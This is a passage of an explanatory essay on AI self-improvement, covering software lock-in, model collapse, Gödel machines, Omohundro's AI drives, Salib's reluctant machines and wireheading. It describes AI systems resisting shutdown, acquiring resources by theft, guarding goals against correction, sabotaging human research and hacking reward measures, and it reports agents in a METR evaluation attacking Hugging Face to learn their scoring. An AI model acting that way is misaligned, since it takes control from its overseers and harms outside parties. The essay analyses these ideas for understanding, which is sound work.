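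Lanier thought some of these failings might arise even if non-human agents wrote the code. A seed AI under pressure to show a gain in each round would also have to choose between a quick patch and a redesign that takes much more work. But lock-in depends on how hard the old design is to replace, and if a machine can rewrite ten million lines of code in an afternoon, it has much less reason to keep the old ones. Vinge made a similar point about infrastructure in his 1998 symposium replies, predicting that new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old.

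Lanier also argued that software and living things both seem to build up layers that change at different speeds, such as operating systems below applications, or inborn traits below learned ones in the human mind. Some of his colleagues expected a neural network running on Linux to grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. He answered that in every known example, a layer that changes fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, quickly evolve resistance to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

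Jaron Lanier pictured a future of excellent hardware and mediocre software as "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone alive works to maintain computers. Speaking to programmers at the USENIX conference, Vinge (2005) described "Legacy Software Forever", a future much like his later Age of Failed Dreams. Once hardware stops improving, some programmers are relieved that they will finally have time to do things properly, but programmers mostly dig through ancient code or reinvent what it already does.

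### Kurzweil's reply, and how the claims fared

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people immersed in today's difficulties to miss the longer trend. He denied that complex software has to be brittle, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor critical-care patients. He also thought machine intelligence would not need vast amounts of explicit code, because self-organising methods such as neural networks can produce complex behaviour that their designers did not write line by line. He expected these methods to be less brittle for that reason.

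Lanier said that computers responded more slowly to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier, and Kurzweil invited him to try using an old one. The programmer Dan Luu later measured the delay with a high-speed camera. Computers from the 1970s and 1980s commonly took 30 to 50 milliseconds to show a typed character, while modern ones often took 100 to 200 in a terminal window. A table from the research lab Ink & Switch, which partly reuses Luu's measurements, includes an iMac G4 running Mac OS 9, a machine closer to the date of Lanier's claim. It took 70 milliseconds, compared with 30 for an Apple IIe and 60 for a Commodore PET. These are informal tests of a few machines, but they support Lanier's claim. Kurzweil had said that old software was not better in any respect, but it probably did respond faster. His explanation, that people keep asking for new features instead of a faster response,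 could still account for the delay without any lock-in.

Lanier's other example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier, it had taken an hour, and now it took all night on a far better machine. Nobody can check those times, but his reasoning is sound. If a program has to compare every file with every other, twice as many files means four times the work, so a computer twice as fast will still take twice as long.

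Kurzweil wrote that he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot when a faulty instrument gave a false height, and the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle much too early. The crew reacted too late and nine people died. Software on a later model, the 737 MAX, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor, and the two crashes that followed in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had added that software after fitting larger engines to an airframe from the 1960s instead of designing a new aircraft. The MAX is an example of both brittleness and lock-in, although software has helped make flying very safe overall.

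Kurzweil's best argument against lock-in was the Internet. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) describes cars and freeways as a technology that society could not get out of, although it did not scale cheaply. Kurzweil asked why, if complex infrastructure causes lock-in, every aspect of the Internet kept expanding. The Internet did keep expanding, but parts of it hardly changed. Its original addressing scheme allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a replacement, IPv6, in 1998, but more than a quarter of a century later only about half of Google's users connect to it over IPv6. The introduction to *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an extract from his first book, says that decades-old programming decisions still determine the Internet's structure. A locked-in part evidently need not stop a system from growing, because engineers can work around it, as they did here by letting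 many devices share one address.

Kurzweil thought there was little pressure to replace roads because communication was increasingly meeting the same needs. So far, communication has not taken the place of travel. Airlines carried about 1.7 billion passengers in 2001 and about 4.5 billion in 2019.

He also predicted that a thousand dollars would buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, and that the software would follow around 2030. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second. A graphics card that cost $700 in 2020 performed about 30 thousand billion, several hundred times fewer, although nobody knows how many a brain needs. The strongest AI systems of 2026 came from training neural networks on data, whereas he had expected the main route to be copying the brain. He did correctly predict that self-organising methods would matter more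 than hand-written rules.

Lanier's claim that nobody could write software to start the process looks weaker now that language models rewrite the programs around them. His rule about layers has a mixed record. Language models mostly run on Linux, the system he complained about, yet they do things no program on Linux did in 2000. The old bottom layer did not prevent a large change above it. But the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine modified their own tools within hours and could not change the language model underneath, much as Lanier would have predicted.

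### The hardware lottery

Old hardware can also affect which ideas look good. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need a great many multiplications done at once, and ordinary processors do them one after another. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, turned out to be able to do them at the same time.

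Two experiments show how much the hardware mattered. In 2012 a team at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines, using 16,000 processor cores in total. A year later, a group led from Stanford trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips. Neural networks had looked like a poor idea for two decades partly because people were testing them on the wrong hardware.

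Hooker feared that the success of neural networks would make it harder for the next neglected method to catch on. Manufacturers design chips to multiply large grids of numbers, so methods that rely on other operations run slowly, look bad in comparisons and attract little money. Fraser Mince, Hooker and colleagues tested part of this argument in *The Grand Illusion* (2023) by moving popular machine-learning software from one type of chip to another. Some packages lost more than 40 per cent of their key functions, and others still worked but became too slow to use.

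Researchers have also adapted new ideas to existing chips. Mamba, a 2023 design that handles long texts differently from the usual transformer, initially made little use of the multiplication units that fill much of a modern chip. In 2024 its inventors, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, reformulated the mathematics to use those units, which made the core calculation two to eight times faster. This could mean that good ideas can overcome a poor fit with existing chips, or that ideas survive only if they can be made to resemble the dominant design. It is hard to tell which, because the ideas that lost never got the investment needed to show their potential.

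A self-improving program would face the same problem if it judged each new design by running it on the chips it already had. It might reject a design that would be ten times better on a chip nobody has built. To avoid this, it would have to pair each design with the hardware that suits it before comparing them, which is slower and involves much more guesswork.

### A machine that accepts only proofs

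In the hardware lottery, the available chips distort the test of which research ideas are best. Lanier noticed that people can also adapt to a bad test. He wrote that Americans were borrowing money they did not need because simple credit-rating programs rewarded them for it. They then seemed to work because everyone was behaving as the programs required.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, tried to design a self-improving machine whose test could not mislead it. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that it should:

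1. The programmers supply an initial program, which acts in the world and earns rewards. They also supply a list of axioms, the statements from which all the machine's proofs must start.
2. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what the programmers assume about its surroundings, and a utility function. The utility function is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
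3. While the initial program works, another part of the machine searches through possible proofs.
4. The search looks for one kind of theorem, which says that running a particular piece of new code now gives higher utility than continuing to search.
5. If the search finds such a proof, the machine runs the new code. This code may replace any of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

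Schmidhuber claimed that, because of the fourth step, such a machine cannot get stuck on a local optimum. An ordinary hill-climbing program accepts a change if it improves on the current version. The Gödel machine accepts a change only if making it is also better than continuing to search for alternatives.

Suppose a self-improving machine has 100 hours left and earns one point an hour. Rewrite A would double its earnings but delete the proof searcher. If the machine keeps searching, it will find rewrite B after ten hours, and B earns five points an hour. A hill-climber takes A immediately and ends with 200 points. Waiting for B earns 10 points and then 450, for a total of 460, so the claim that A beats further searching is false and a Gödel machine cannot prove it. If A left the searcher running at the same speed, the machine could adopt A and later B, earning 20 points and then 450. That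 is better than waiting, so A would be acceptable.

This is a clever solution, but "optimal" here means the best choice given the axioms and what the machine can prove from them. If the axioms describe the machine's surroundings incorrectly, it can prove that a rewrite is beneficial and be wrong. Schmidhuber also allowed the machine to rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change is good according to the current one. If the programmers choose a slightly wrong utility function, the machine will judge every proposed correction by that wrong standard.

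The machine must also ignore many good rewrites because it cannot prove that they are improvements. Kurt Gödel, the mathematician after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber acknowledged that this limits the machine even with unlimited computing power. Replacements that also reason by proof are especially hard to justify. The machine cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot show in general that whatever its successor proves will be true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in 2013 and found only partial solutions.

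Before a Gödel machine makes even its first change, it has to prove that the change will improve its performance. Such proofs are extremely hard to find for a complicated program in an uncertain world, so the machine could search for as long as it runs and still keep a poor original design. Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the changes the machine makes. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work. Later systems that borrowed the name replaced proofs with benchmark tests, so they can improve in practice but lack the theorem's guarantee.

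### Models that learn from their own output

Training adjusts a language model to better predict a large collection of text. That text is the standard for the model, which has no axioms or proofs. If an earlier model wrote the text, the earlier model's mistakes become part of the standard.

Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains a certain rare word, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the word. If none does, a new model trained only on those sentences will not learn the word or pass it on. The word might instead appear three times by luck and become more common, but it can still disappear in any later generation, and once gone it cannot come back. Over enough generations, rare things disappear and the text becomes more uniform.

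Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it write text, and trained the next generation on that text. The errors built up, and by the ninth generation the continuation of a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In another version, each generation kept 10 per cent of the original articles in its training data, and performance fell only slightly.

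*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, asked what happens if nobody throws the old data away. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new text to everything before it. In a simple statistical model, where the task is to fit a straight-line relationship, they could calculate the answer exactly. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times as large. With accumulation, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data. It can shift the fit only a tenth as far, and because the error depends on the square of the shift, it adds a hundredth as much. The total is therefore

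1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6, or about 1.64

times the error of the first generation, however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models and with models of images and molecules gave similar results, with performance deteriorating under replacement and staying roughly stable under accumulation.

Accumulation is closer to what happens in practice, since new text on the web does not delete the old. But it only keeps the error within bounds, and a self-improving system is supposed to get better. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that if synthetic data make up a fixed share of the total, even 1 per cent, then beyond some point more data may bring no further improvement. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether later generations keep getting worse, not whether larger training sets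 keep making a model better. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict, and argued that the most alarming forecasts assume conditions that developers would not choose, such as discarding all the real data.

Developers can also check a model's output before training on it. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The rules of chess determined who had won each game, so every round of training used reliable information from outside the program. Tests that code either passes or fails can play a similar role for a language model.

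Most subjects have no such referee, and an imperfect one brings the original problem back. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a model that trains repeatedly on its own output after a verifier, either a person or a better model, has filtered it. At first the model improves, because the filter removes more errors than it introduces. Over many rounds it settles on the answers the verifier favours. If the verifier is slightly biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. The mathematics covers only the linear case, and the experiments tested only that case and a small model of handwritten digits. The result still closely matches lock-in of a test, because the model keeps learning but ends up reproducing the verifier's mistakes.

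### Bostrom's tracks

In a mailing-list post, *Attractors and Values*, Nick Bostrom (1997) asked whether a whole civilisation could end up this way. He defined a "track" as a course of development that a civilisation, once started on it, is unlikely to leave unless a large outside force intervenes. His "track hypothesis" says that the future of any civilisation like ours contains only one or a few tracks.

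He illustrated this with a story he admitted was somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, either religion A or religion B appears, with about equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and adaptable that they come to dominate their culture. They then use new technologies, such as drugs and electrodes, to secure their position and win converts. As the religion gets stronger, it gets better at becoming stronger, until it controls the Earth and starts converting the rest of the universe into giant prayer wheels. The wheels praise either A or B, and the whole outcome depends on which religion happened to come first.

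The serious argument is that advancing technology gives people more power and growing knowledge helps them foresee its effects, so the world conforms more closely to what the powerful want. People could also reshape their own desires to match the ones they would like to have. If influential people share only a few highest-level desires, the world can settle into only a few final states. Bostrom's candidates included the greatest total pleasure, the greatest amount of deep or religious experience, maximal reproduction, and practical goods such as safety and computing power. He also included involuntary extinction, which could happen even if nobody valued it.

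In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's essay, Bostrom tied the hypothesis to his view that a superintelligence would inherit its makers' values. It would gradually arrange matter into whatever structures contained the most of what it valued, so the values that influential people held around the time it was built would decide the outcome. Lock-in slows improvement in Lanier's software, whereas a civilisation on one of Bostrom's tracks improves as fast as it can, and each improvement makes it better at staying on its track.

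One weak point is the assumption that people have only a few basic values. Bostrom thought that people play golf because it is fun, and would give it up if direct brain stimulation were much more fun and had no side effects, but plenty of golfers would refuse. If people value thousands of different things for their own sake, the future has many more possible outcomes, including mixtures.

The hypothesis also depends on one set of values prevailing. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors, but in the same symposium Sandberg listed the conditions for the owner of a technology to dominate everyone else. The technology would have to be unstoppable by any other, even by simple means such as hiding. The owner would need a long enough lead to prevent rivals from developing anything similar, a way to detect their attempts, and the will to use its power despite desperate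 counterattacks. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, and Sandberg expected superintelligence to emerge among early prototypes and competing groups. His argument is weaker if self-improvement is very fast, because a lead of a few weeks might then be enough.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) placed such outcomes in a wider classification. *Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, quotes a definition of an existential risk as one that would either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of Bostrom's categories, "bangs", covers extinction in a sudden disaster. Two others correspond to the failures that people who doubted the singularity had in mind.

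In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into anything greater. One way this could happen is technological arrest, which Moore (2016) summarises as people finding that they cannot push their technology any further. The stall must be permanent, which is a demanding condition. Neural networks disappointed people for decades before they worked, so a century without progress would not show that the next century must fail too. Arrest would require a lasting obstacle, such as a limit in physics or a problem beyond any mind that people could build.

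In a "shriek", people or their successors reach a posthuman stage, with abilities far beyond present human ones, but realise only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom's examples include a badly designed superintelligence, a repressive world government, and a single uploaded mind (a human mind copied into a computer) that improves itself until it controls everything. Self-improvement could work perfectly in the first and last cases. Whoever was in charge might also be satisfied with the result, since they would judge it by the values that had produced it.

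History gives little reason to think values can be locked in on this scale. Religions that have survived for two thousand years have split and changed, partly because each generation had to learn them again and learned something slightly different. Bostrom's tracks require values to stay the same while the civilisation holding them changes almost beyond recognition. A machine that could copy its goals exactly into its successor might keep values fixed in this way, if it had a reason to.

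## Why would a machine want to improve itself?

A machine that can improve itself might not do so, as Good recognised in 1962, but most versions of the runaway argument assume that it will keep improving itself. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it picks the moves most likely to lead to a win, which need not involve feelings. A machine that picks all its actions this way will improve itself only if doing so serves its goals.

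### Yudkowsky's machine without a goal

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky proposed a machine that would start without any final goal and look for one. With the steps filled in, the reasoning he wanted to give it was:

1. Some outcomes may really be better than others, and a clever enough mind could discover which.
2. The machine does not yet know which outcomes these are.
3. A more intelligent machine is more likely to find out, and better able to bring them about.
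4. The machine should therefore make itself more intelligent.

He called this an interim goal system, and it makes self-improvement the first thing the machine does. He also thought it safer than a fixed goal. A machine ordered to serve humans might come to count robots as human, for example, and would keep obeying its orders however badly it was reasoning. If its goals depended entirely on its reasoning, a mistake would make the structure collapse and leave the machine "inert".

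This design could stall even if the machine makes no mistakes. If there are no facts about what is good, a machine that reasons well will eventually work this out. Step 1 then fails, and the machine has no reason left to do anything. A machine that reasons badly might keep going. It might wrongly conclude that the ultimate good is to have as many computers as possible, and pursue that with all its intelligence. Yudkowsky's safeguard would not catch this error, because it only catches errors that leave the machine without a goal.

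He knew that people might not survive the result. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity, and that a superintelligence would exterminate people only for reasons they would accept if they were intelligent enough to understand them. This assumed that moral questions have true answers, and he admitted that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality is arbitrary and depends on the observer.

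Bostrom, writing in the same symposium, thought it was a mistake to expect a machine to adopt a worthy goal once it was intelligent enough. People may sometimes do this, but a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He thought one could plausibly exist whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build it. *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) quotes his 2003 paper, which uses paperclips instead of benches and describes the machine converting first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

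Bostrom claimed that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he later named the orthogonality thesis, and that the machine would not give up its goal. If it considered whether to stop caring about paperclips, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and reject it because there would be fewer. For the same reason, he expected a civilisation to stay on course once a superintelligence shared its makers' values.

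### Friendliness on purpose

Yudkowsky came to agree with Bostrom. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) made "Friendliness", roughly benevolence towards people, the machine's top goal, and no longer relied on the machine to discover the good by itself. Every other goal, including self-improvement, was worth pursuing only as far as it served Friendliness. A Friendly AI would improve itself because a cleverer machine can help people more, and it would reject an improvement that made it less Friendly.

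Programmers will describe Friendliness wrongly. Yudkowsky's answer was to have the machine treat their description as evidence about what they meant. If the programmers later said they had made a mistake, the machine would revise its understanding of the goal. A machine that took the original wording as the goal itself would have a reason to resist the correction. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid locking in a bad test, but his approach still requires the programmers to get at least the correction procedure right.

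In December 2004, Yudkowsky explained to the SL4 list why he had been "so mistaken" about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. When he was young, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought the two were linked in humans, and in arguing for this he convinced himself that they were linked in machines too, where the link does not hold. He now thought that a Friendly AI was harder to build than one that merely improved itself, so the dangerous kind was likely to come first unless somebody made a deliberate effort. He had also given up what he called probabilistic self-modification, in which a program makes changes that will probably turn out well but might not.

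### A machine that learns from happy faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested in 2001 that machines could learn what to value from people's reactions. Engineers would first train a simple machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build that ability into a more powerful machine as its source of reward, so that it learned to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard described this as giving the machine an innate love for all humans.

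Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. If it learns from photographs, "this person is happy" and "this picture contains a smile" fit nearly all the examples equally well, so the training doesn't determine which one the machine will pursue. The difference matters little until the machine can manufacture smiles directly, rather than only making people smile by telling jokes or fetching drinks.

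Hibbard replied in 2006 that Yudkowsky was assuming a foolishly bad version of the idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than any person does, and that this system would certainly not mistake molecular smileys for happy people.

This deals with the smileys but not with the general problem. A recogniser can be very accurate on what people normally show it and still fail badly on inputs designed to fool it. In 2013 researchers found that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a good image-recognition program misidentify it completely. A powerful machine whose reward depended on a recogniser would in effect be searching for such inputs. Even with a perfect recogniser, the machine could make people happy by giving them drugs, which most of them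 would not want.

### Would it have better things to do?

The loop continues only if the machine keeps working on its own intelligence, whatever goal its programmers choose. In his 1998 comment, Max More mentioned in passing that fast human-level machines might find other pursuits just as interesting. In the same symposium, the physicist Michael Nielsen developed a similar doubt, though about power rather than self-improvement. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and suggested that very intelligent beings may have neither the inclination nor the ability to dominate every part of life. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, and machines might likewise occupy a niche that people barely use, leaving much of human life as it was.

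The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known answer to doubts like these in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Self-improvement is one. A machine with a goal takes the action that serves the goal best, and one possible action is changing its own software or hardware. Unlike most actions, improving its design helps with everything the machine does afterwards.

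Suppose a program solves one problem a day and has 1,000 days left. If it spent the first 50 days on a rewrite that made it 10 per cent faster, it would solve 1,045 problems in the remaining 950 days, compared with 1,000 without it. The rewrite is therefore worth doing even though the program's only goal is to solve problems. On this argument, More's machines would improve themselves because it would help with their other pursuits, just as a better brain would have helped Feynman with physics even though he did not want to be president.

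With only 500 days left, the same rewrite would cut the total from 500 problems to 495. The drive therefore depends on how long the machine expects to run and how long each improvement takes. If improvements get harder to find, as Hanson expected, a machine with an ordinary goal will eventually do better to stop looking and get on with its work. Omohundro gives the machine a reason to search for improvements but does not show that there will always be another one worth the effort.

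### Why the machine would guard its goal

The second part of Omohundro's argument concerns what the machine would keep. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro described a machine with circular preferences, which prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It could drive in circles until it ran out of petrol, with each leg seeming like an improvement. Under an old theorem in economics, an agent with no such weaknesses must behave as if it had a utility function, which gives every possible future a number, and always chose the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro thought that self-improving machines would find and remove their weaknesses, and so fit the theory much better than people do.

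A machine that rewrites itself also needs to know its goals. Its programmers may have left them implicit in an algorithm, where a later rewrite could easily damage them. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the machine would therefore state its current goals clearly before changing anything else. It would then protect them, because it judges every action by its current utility function, and replacing that function nearly always scores badly. Omohundro compared this to someone deciding whether to try crack cocaine, who can foresee that he might be blissfully happy as an addict, by the addict's standards, and still not want that future.

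The argument implies other drives too. A machine whose utility is the number of chess games it wins will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't win games while off. It will also look for more energy and computing power, and will steal them if nothing in its goals or surroundings discourages theft. This is a problem for Nielsen's peaceful niches, because machines with no interest in ruling people might still compete with them for electricity.

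Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a utility function that refers to itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds a machine whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible, and one that finds a more capable machine with the same goals and destroys itself to make room for it. Nobody would set out to build most of these machines. Hibbard (2014) accepted much of the reasoning but disliked the word "drive". He preferred to speak of unintended instrumental actions, because the machine is only ever maximising its utility.

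Other critics thought the argument fails for real programs. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, points out that programmers define a program's goal relative to a particular search space. For a chess program, this space consists of legal moves, and "winning" has no meaning outside it. More computing power would help the program choose better moves but would never lead it to consider defending its power supply.

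This is right about chess programs, but it applies less well to an agent that can run any command on a computer connected to the Internet, because its search space is roughly everything a computer can do. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that they also worked hard to get better Internet access because it might be generally useful. That looks a lot like one of Omohundro's drives, but the agents did not try to redesign themselves. They had also learned from human writing, in which people seek useful resources all the time, so their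 behaviour does not show that a machine of any design would do the same.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered four objections to the theory. One draws on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If a clever enough machine would both discover such facts and act on them, Yudkowsky's hope of 1998 could still come true. Another is that humans, the only highly intelligent beings anyone has studied, have messy motivations rather than neat utility functions. Häggström found none of the objections conclusive but thought they were a reason for caution about predictions based on the theory.

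### When is a rewrite worth the risk?

Omohundro's two main drives, to improve the machine's design and to preserve its goals, can conflict because a new design might not have the same goals. Omohundro (2008) noted that many self-modifications would be bad from the system's own point of view, and expected the system to study itself carefully to avoid them.

Suppose that a machine values its future with its present design at 100. A rewrite would make it more capable, which would be worth 130 if its goals survived. If they did not, the new version would spend its abilities on something else, which is worth 0 to the machine making the decision. With p as the chance that the goals survive, the rewrite is worth 130p, and the machine should accept it only if

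130p > 100, or p > 0.77

A machine that is 90 per cent sure of keeping its goals should go ahead, since the rewrite is worth 117, but one that is only 60 per cent sure should refuse, since it is worth 78. The larger the gain, the less sure the machine needs to be. It should be more than 95 per cent sure before accepting a rewrite that adds 5 per cent to the value of its future, but only 10 per cent sure if the rewrite would make its future ten times as valuable. Cautious machines might therefore turn down many small improvements and still accept a very large one.

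Even a machine that follows this rule may eventually lose its goals. If it accepts ten rewrites in a row, each with a 90 per cent chance of preserving its goals, the chance that the original goals survive all ten is only 35 per cent. The rewriting would not stop once they were lost, because the new version would face the same kind of choice and judge it by its new goals.

### Salib's reluctant machines

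In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in effect that p will be too low. He takes the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI and applies them to an AI deciding whether to create one. The economist Joshua Gans had already built a formal model in which an AI declines to improve itself, but he assumed that the AI could improve itself only by creating specialised, power-seeking helpers, and that it could not make them share its goals.

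Salib's example is an AI rewarded during training by a formula that counts the paperclips it makes. Suppose it trains a more capable successor with a copy of the same formula. If the formula counts only the paperclips that each machine makes itself, the two compete for metal, and the successor is stronger. The AI could avoid this by having both machines share a single score, but neither would necessarily care about that score.

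A machine learns to pursue whatever went along with reward during training, which may not be what the reward formula measures. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests. Each chest needed a key, and keys were always scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every key it saw. When the researchers put it in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Similarly, people evolved to care about food and sex for their own sake, not as means of spreading their genes.

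The first paperclip AI may have learned to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting paperclips is quicker and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, and so count as an improvement by the formula, but the first machine would see it as wasting metal that could have been bent. The first machine cannot simply copy the value it places on bending into the successor, because that value is spread across billions of numbers in a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret. Retraining its own network would carry the same risk as building a separate machine.

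Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and making the improved version share its goals (alignment).

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, according to Salib |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
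| Improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Seeing the risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can do it safely | Low |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do it at all | Low |
| Alignment, seeing the risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, seeing the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

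He thinks that easier abilities will come first. Almost anyone can understand why a smarter machine with different goals is dangerous, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He noted that GPT-4 could explain the risk well but was not much good at AI research. He therefore considers the third row by far the most likely, and predicts that progress will level off for a while once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that if alignment turned out to be the easy part, people would probably solve it soon too, and the dangerous rows would be less dangerous than they look.

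A group of reluctant AIs could still end up in an arms race, each improving itself for fear that another would. Salib thinks they might be better than people at avoiding this, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. They might even sabotage human research to stop people from building their replacements.

### Improvements that leave the goals alone

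Salib's argument is strongest for a machine that would have to retrain the network that stores its goals. But many improvements are much less drastic. A machine could run on faster chips, copy itself, learn more facts or write better tools. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at coding while their language model stayed the same, so there is little reason to think their goals changed, if they had any.

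Salib discusses two of these routes, faster hardware and copying. He agrees that faster hardware is relatively safe, but says that the machine might need to build a chip factory, which people would notice. A mind running at enormous speed might also develop different priorities. Copies start with identical goals, but if the goal is "metal that I bend", each copy's "I" refers to itself, so the copies become rivals. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies do. These are real risks, although a machine could reduce them by giving its copies short tasks and deleting each copy afterwards.

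The machine could also make changes gradually and keep a backup. Salib, posting as petersalib on the Alignment Forum, replied that a version whose goals had changed would not want to go back. That is a good objection if the changed version is in charge, but a cautious machine could first test the changed version in isolation. In the example above, suppose a failed rewrite leaves the machine with 80 instead of 0, because it can restore the backup but loses some time. The rewrite is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above 40 per cent, down from 77 per cent without the backup.

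The machine may also be unable to keep its present design, because developers usually retire a model when they have a better one. If the machine expects to be replaced, so that refusing the rewrite is worth 20 instead of 100, a 15 per cent chance of preserving its goals is enough to justify accepting. Salib sees the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is equally a reason for them to take risks in their own research.

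Caution might also be weakest in the machines that people would most want to be cautious. A machine with a simple goal, such as counting paperclips, may be able to check more easily that its goal would stay the same after a redesign than a machine that cares about everything people care about. The paperclip machine could go ahead because it was 95 per cent sure its goal would be kept, while the benevolent machine waited because it was only 60 per cent sure.

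Salib assumes that the machine decides whether to improve itself. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively...*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor agrees that an AI may well be unable to build a more powerful AI that shares its values, but argues that this makes little difference, because once AIs are clever enough to do the work, their makers will have them do it. EURISKO and the self-rewriting coding agents needed no motive of their own, because their programmers gave them the task of changing themselves. They also made progress by trial and error without understanding any risk. Salib recognises that people could use such programs to improve AI and calls this a serious danger. He does not count it as self-improvement, because he is answering the claim that a goal-seeking machine would choose to improve itself. His argument therefore does not cover many of the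 programs that have improved themselves so far.

People who accept Omohundro's reasoning have not been persuaded. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will", but warns that they may not do so in ways people would like. In both Salib's account and the website's, the new version's goals matter enormously to the old one, but the accounts differ on how hard it will be for a machine to preserve its goals.

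### Cheating the measure

Some machines might stop trying to improve themselves because it is easier to raise their own measure of success directly than to do what the measure was meant to track. In EURISKO, for example, a heuristic earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to other heuristics' discoveries. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated the reward centres of their own brains.

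Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed this mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined ideally intelligent agents with unlimited computing power and gave each one a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent could program to change what it observed. They compared four kinds of agent:

- An agent that maximises reward sets the box to show the highest reward all the time.
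- An agent with a goal defined by what it observes sets the box to show the goal achieved.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations sets the box to show something perfectly predictable.
- An agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it already knows what the box would show and so learns nothing from it.

High intelligence does not protect against wireheading, since these agents are as intelligent as the mathematics allows. Once a reward-maximising agent has set its box, a better design can't increase its reward any further, so it would stop improving itself if it judged itself safe. Ring and Orseau also found that, if the world can alter the agent's code, under reasonable assumptions the reward-maximiser behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. An agent that judged itself under threat might therefore improve itself to defend the box better, and could be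 dangerous.

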